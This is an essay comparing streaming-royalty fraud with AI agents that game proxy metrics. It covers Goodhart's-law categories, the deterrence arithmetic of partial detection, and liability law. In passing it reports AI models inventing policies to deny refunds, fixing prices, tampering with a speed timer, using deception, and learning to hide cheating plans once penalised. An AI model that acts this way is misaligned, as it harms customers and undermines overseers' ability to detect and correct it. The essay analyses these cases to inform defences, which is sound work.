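Even complete records could leave some cases unclear. Suppose a musician tells an agent to find more listeners, and it pays $300 to a marketing service that turns out to use bots. The fake plays would be identical whether the agent knew about the bots and chose to commit fraud, or believed the service's advertising, a mistake many human musicians have made.

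## What do the human fraud cases tell us about AI agents?

The fraud cases suggest that a capable optimiser, whether a person or an AI agent, will look for the easiest way to raise a proxy it is rewarded for. They also suggest that if detection catches only some of the cheating, the optimiser will move to forms that are harder to detect.

The objection to the comparison is that Smith knew the rule, lied about breaking it and could go to prison. A trained system may not intend to break a rule or deceive anyone, and nobody can jail it. How much this matters depends on the agent. The agent that drove a boat in circles had no concept of a rule, whereas some recent models have described price-fixing as illegal and then considered it anyway.

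### Which kind of Goodhart effect is each fraud?

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort the ways a proxy can fail into four types. They call whoever relies on the proxy the "regulator", which here means a streaming service, an advertiser or an AI company.

- **Regressional:** the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone.
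- **Extremal:** the usual relationship breaks down at extreme values. Someone who plays 1,500 tracks a month probably likes music more than someone who plays 500, but an account that plays 19,080 isn't an even keener listener.
- **Causal:** the regulator's own intervention breaks the link, as when a school raises its pupils' marks without teaching them anything.
- **Adversarial:** somebody else, with different goals, breaks the link.

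All the frauds are adversarial, but Manheim and Garrabrant divide that type further. In a "cobra effect", the regulator's reward creates the motive. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. Formally, the reward adds the regulator's metric to whatever the agent wanted before:

agent's new goal = agent's old goal + regulator's metric

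The agent then finds a cause of the metric that the regulator had ignored because it had never varied. Both listeners and software can generate plays, but a streaming service could ignore plays from software when hardly anyone ran bots.

There is also a non-causal version, in which the agent fakes nothing but selects whatever scores best. In "adversarial misalignment", the agent already has its own goal and exploits a metric that the regulator uses to choose between options. Manheim and Garrabrant don't discuss streaming, but their categories fit it fairly well:

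| Conduct | Closest type | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bot plays for royalties | Cobra effect | Royalties create the motive, and software replaces listeners |
| Fake ad views on the operator's own pages | Cobra effect | Ad payments create the motive, and software replaces visitors |
| Noise cut into 30-second tracks | Non-causal cobra effect | People really play the tracks, but uploaders choose the length that pays most |
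| Fake reviews | Adversarial misalignment | The seller already wants sales and distorts the ratings that guide shoppers |
| Fake plays bought to impress a playlist editor | Adversarial misalignment | The musician wants a place on the list, not the royalties |

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category. The table supports this, because the cases it lists need different remedies. User-centric payment can make bots unprofitable for someone who wants royalties, but it does little to deter a musician who only wants to look popular.

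Training an AI model doesn't always involve an adversary. When El and Zou kept whichever sales pitch customers preferred, they did the selecting themselves, and any drift towards exaggeration could be regressional or extremal. A model that alters the timer measuring its speed is more like Smith, because it changes the metric without doing the work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left adversarial effects out of its results because the models it tested weren't powerful enough to manipulate the proxy. It warned that its findings might not hold once models could do so.

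The fraud cases are therefore most informative about agents that can work out how they are scored. Discounting high scores or limiting how hard the system optimises may be enough for a weaker system. A fix based on past behaviour can fail against an agent that understands the scoring, because the agent changes its behaviour in response.

### Does an agent need to intend fraud?

An agent can do the same damage as Smith without having his state of mind. Fortune (2025) described a working paper from the Wharton School and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in which AI trading programs, operating on their own in simulated markets, fixed prices for a collective profit. Anyone trading against them in such a market would lose the same amount whether or not the programs understood that they were fixing prices.

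Other agents leave records that look much more like evidence of intent. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, working with Andon Labs, had 20 commercial models run the company's simulated vending machine. They neither told the models to break rules nor told them not to. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026), some models invented company policies to avoid processing returns, and Soltes called the misconduct deliberate. He said the models' reasoning logs can sometimes read like evidence of *mens rea*, the criminal-law term for a guilty mind.

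Soltes and Jung also charged the agents for the computing they used, so deliberating cost them money. Some agents went from weighing refund requests carefully to dismissing most of them, often without reading them. The operator's pricing produced this habit, though people can develop it too. An agent charged for every minute it spends checking whether a promotion is legitimate has a reason to skip that work.

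Intent matters much less to a streaming service than to a prosecutor, because the service can refuse to pay for fake plays whatever the agent intended. But intent does affect how an agent might respond to a rule, because an agent that recognises fraud can refuse to commit it, or can hide it.

### What deters an agent, and what deters its operator?

A fine might deter an AI agent even though prison can't. An agent that is trying to maximise a bank balance should treat a likely fine as a cost. Claude Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund requests because it saw no clear penalty, which suggests that a penalty might have changed its decision. But a fine would work only if losing money interfered with the goal the operator had set. If the goal was plays rather than money, the agent could lose the whole balance and still achieve its goal.

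*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that punishing an AI system makes little sense, because people can't meaningfully blame it and the same AI can reappear as another instance. Deterrence therefore has to reach a person or company. Delegating to an AI makes that harder because it weakens people's scruples as well as the evidence against them.

The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. People were significantly more likely to cheat when they could delegate the act to an AI agent, especially if they only had to set a high-level goal and didn't have to give dishonest instructions. "Raise my royalties" is such a goal, and it also gives investigators very little evidence to use in court.

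The effect on deterrence can be large. For an operator deciding whether to take the risk,

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of being held responsible × size of penalty

Suppose a fraud would bring in $10,000, the chance of detection is one in two, and the penalty is $30,000. If emails like Smith's make responsibility certain, the expected penalty is $15,000 and the fraud isn't worth it. If a vague instruction lowers the chance of responsibility to one in five, the expected penalty is only $3,000. Raising the penalty fivefold would restore the deterrent, but courts would then punish the few people they held responsible five times as heavily. A smaller penalty that doesn't require proof of intent avoids this, provided an innocent person can appeal.

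### Do warnings teach evasion?

Smith's history seems to offer a clear lesson for AI training, that a cheat who is warned but keeps the money learns to cheat more carefully. His distributor first warned him in March 2018, and within seven months he was asking for more songs with fewer plays on each.

Smith was hiding his fraud before any known warning. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he told a helper in May 2017 to make up names and addresses for bot accounts, ten months before the distributor's first message. The warnings may have taught him what to change, but it is too simple to say that they taught him to hide.

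Second, he faced more than warnings. The distributor planned to remove all his releases in October 2018, and a streaming service withheld money in 2019. That May, he complained that a song "comes down" if it gets too many plays. He was describing a penalty that applied to the most conspicuous songs and let the rest keep earning money. So the evidence that partial penalties taught him to spread out his plays is stronger than the evidence about warnings.

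OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that penalising a model during training for openly planning to cheat could teach it to hide the plan and keep cheating.

The resemblance to Smith is real, but the process is different. Smith read a message, guessed what had given him away and changed his method. Training needs no such guess. It makes behaviour that scores well more likely, so if a penalty falls only on cheating that somebody detects, undetected cheating gains ground by default. A warning that never affects the score gives training nothing to respond to. (An agent already at work is another matter, because it can read a warning and adjust its plan, as Smith did.)

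An invented example shows when a penalty teaches evasion. Honest work earns $2 and faking plays earns $10. The streaming service catches 90% of fake plays if they all go to one song, but only 10% if they are spread over many songs.

| Average earnings | Warning only | Loses the earnings if caught | Also pays an $80 fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest work | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| Fake plays on one song | $10 | $1 | −$71 |
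| Fake plays spread over many | $10 | $9 | $1 |

Warnings alone give no reason to spread the plays. Taking back the earnings gives a strong reason to, which is roughly the position Smith was in by 2019. Adding the fine makes honest work the best choice, even though the service detects no more than before. Partial detection teaches evasion when the penalty is small compared with what undetected cheating earns, but a larger penalty can prevent that.

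Large penalties also hurt honest people. If the service wrongly flags 1% of honest work, average honest earnings fall to $1.18 under the fine. That is still slightly more than cheating earns, but most honest musicians keep their $2 while a few lose $80. In AI training, heavy penalties for wrongly flagged work could likewise push a model away from legitimate methods that look suspicious.

The example also assumes that the detection rate stays at 10%. If practice improves evasion and detection falls to 2%, spreading out the plays earns $8.20 even with the fine. Unlike the streaming services in Smith's case, an AI company can inspect the system it trains and run the same test many times, so it has a better chance of noticing that detection has stopped working.

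### What becomes cheaper when agents do the work?

Smith's main burdens were obtaining songs, setting up accounts and adjusting to new rules. AI music systems had already made songs easier to obtain. Prosecutors describe setting up the accounts as labour-intensive, and Smith paid helpers for the data entry. Adjusting to new rules took time. About seven months passed between the distributor's first warning and the first plays of generated songs, and another four passed before he signed the contract for a regular supply.

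An agent could plausibly do the data entry and respond to a new policy much faster than a person. Nobody knows how much money this would save, because no known operator has run a scheme this way. Some of Smith's costs wouldn't fall. The $1.3 million he moved onto debit cards went mainly towards subscriptions, which cost the same whether a person or an agent signs up.

This separates defences that rely on effort from those that rely on money:

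| Defence | What it makes the cheat spend | Would an agent reduce it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looking for too many plays on one track | Effort or money to get more songs | Yes, and generated music already has |
| Making accounts tedious to open | Labour | Probably |
| Changing the rules often | Time and skill to adapt | Probably |
| Requiring reviewers to have a history | Labour and waiting | The labour, but not the waiting |
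| Charging for each upload | The fee | No |
| User-centric payment | More in subscriptions than the bots earn back | No, unless somebody else pays |
| Proof of purchase for reviews | Most of the cost of a real product | No |
| Delaying payment | Waiting, with the money at risk | No, though better hiding could make the delay useless |

Under user-centric payment, at the prices used earlier, an operator would still lose $3 a month on every account even if an agent supplied the songs, software and labour for free. Under pro-rata payment, those savings would add to the operator's profit.

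Lower costs could also change who commits fraud. Smith's contract with the AI music company required at least $2,000 a month, which ruled out small schemes. If agents removed most of the fixed costs, a fraud that earned $100 a month might be worth running. About 6,700 such frauds, each lasting a year, would match the $8.09 million that Smith forfeited. Prosecutors could hardly bring thousands of cases over $1,200 each, and no single payee would stand out as Smith did.

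Hypebot's *Apple Music has flagged 2B fraudulent streams* calls streaming manipulation a predictable result of the shared royalty pool and notes that fines and prosecutions deal only with individuals. The royalty pool can't be the whole explanation, since most musicians are paid by the same formula and don't run bots. But the explanation becomes more persuasive as cheating gets easier, because a payout rule applies to thousands of small operators just as it does to one large one.

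### Who is responsible if the agent was told only to raise revenue?

Suppose a musician tells an agent to raise her royalties, and it sets up bot accounts without telling her. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains that in most jurisdictions the agent can't be liable because it isn't a legal person. Any responsibility has to fall on a person or a company.

The royalties are the easiest part to settle. The streaming service can withhold them without deciding what the musician knew, because nobody listened to the songs.

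If the fraud leads to a civil claim, her broad instruction may count against her. Gervais and Nay argue that when someone gives an agent wide discretion, the law usually makes that person bear the risk of how the agent uses it. An employer can be liable for a wrong an employee commits while doing assigned work, and Gervais and Nay would apply the same reasoning to an AI agent with a broad mandate. On this view, she would have a weak excuse if she said the agent went too far, because she chose how much freedom to give it.

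Other writers see more difficulty in holding people liable for what AI agents do. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who staffs a company with unsupervised AI agents, and calls it a challenge to hold the founder liable for the agents' actions. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* points out that tort law traditionally looks for a clear causal link between human intent and harm, while an agent can produce results that nobody programmed or anticipated.

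California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, covers people and companies that build, alter or use AI systems. According to PYMNTS, they can no longer defend themselves by saying the AI caused the harm on its own. The musician therefore can't simply blame the agent, but the law doesn't prove that she meant to defraud anyone.

Criminal law usually requires that proof because, as Just Security explains, most crimes need both an act and a guilty state of mind. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes how an AI agent can carry out the act but can't have the guilty mind, and how its decisions obscure what the human intended. Even the conspiracy charge to which Smith pleaded guilty might not be available, because conspiracy requires an agreement and a musician who dealt only with software probably hasn't made one with anyone.

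Gervais and Nay suggest relying more on recklessness, which means knowingly taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk. In their experiments, agents kept pursuing a goal through repeated failures and used deception in negotiations. As such evidence accumulates, it becomes harder for people who deploy agents to claim they didn't know the risk. But Gervais and Nay focus on high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare, and promoting songs isn't obviously one of them. Wire fraud also requires an intent to defraud, so recklessness may not be enough to convict the musician of it.

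Wilful blindness fits her situation better, since a court can treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it. If her royalties rise from $20 to $5,000 a month while her concerts stay empty, and she tells the agent not to explain the increase, she is in a much worse legal position than if she had never seen the figures.

An instruction to obey the law might help her but wouldn't settle the question. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* describes a hypothetical struggling hospital that tells a billing agent to maximise receipts and to avoid breaking the law. That second instruction is some evidence of good faith, but it is less convincing if the hospital keeps the agent running after someone has questioned its bills.

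Warnings have a legal use even when they don't change behaviour. Cooke reported that the prosecutor at Smith's sentencing stressed that Smith had lied when services questioned him. Once a distributor tells a musician about suspicious plays, she can no longer say she had no reason to check. But if an AI agent handles her email, it might answer the warning and deny everything before she sees it. A service that wants its warnings to count should make sure they reach a person.

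Soltes says the most straightforward answer may be to hold managers responsible for the agents they oversee, but he objects that many of the promised savings disappear if a person must approve every decision. He is right about constant supervision, but the musician doesn't need to approve every post her agent writes. She could require the agent to get her permission before opening accounts or paying for promotion, and ask where any large increase in plays came from.

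Some scholars want responsibility to begin with the AI company. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) outlines a possible division of responsibility in which the developer must make the agent law-following, the deployer is strictly liable if it isn't, and the user must not use an illegal agent. A law-following agent would refuse to fake plays even if the musician ordered it to. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) cautions that much of this work relies on the common-law idea of principal and agent and leaves out other legal traditions. Denmark's data fraud offence, for example, concerns unlawful interference with data processing, so a Danish court might start with that interference rather than the relationship between principal and agent.

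Researchers also disagree about whether ordinary legal tools will work. Kolt (2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work against agents that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, criticises the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive and uses economic analysis to work out when developers and deployers should pay. For streaming fraud, Kolt's concern applies mainly to monitoring each action as it happens. A service can stop the royalties without interpreting the agent's decisions, because the plays leave a record it can check before paying.

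The economic argument for involving the developer is strongest when each customer is unlikely to encounter fraud. If an agent fakes plays for one musician in every 1,000, most musicians will never see a problem or have much reason to look for one. A developer with 100,000 such customers would have about 100 cases, enough to notice the pattern and change the agent for everyone.
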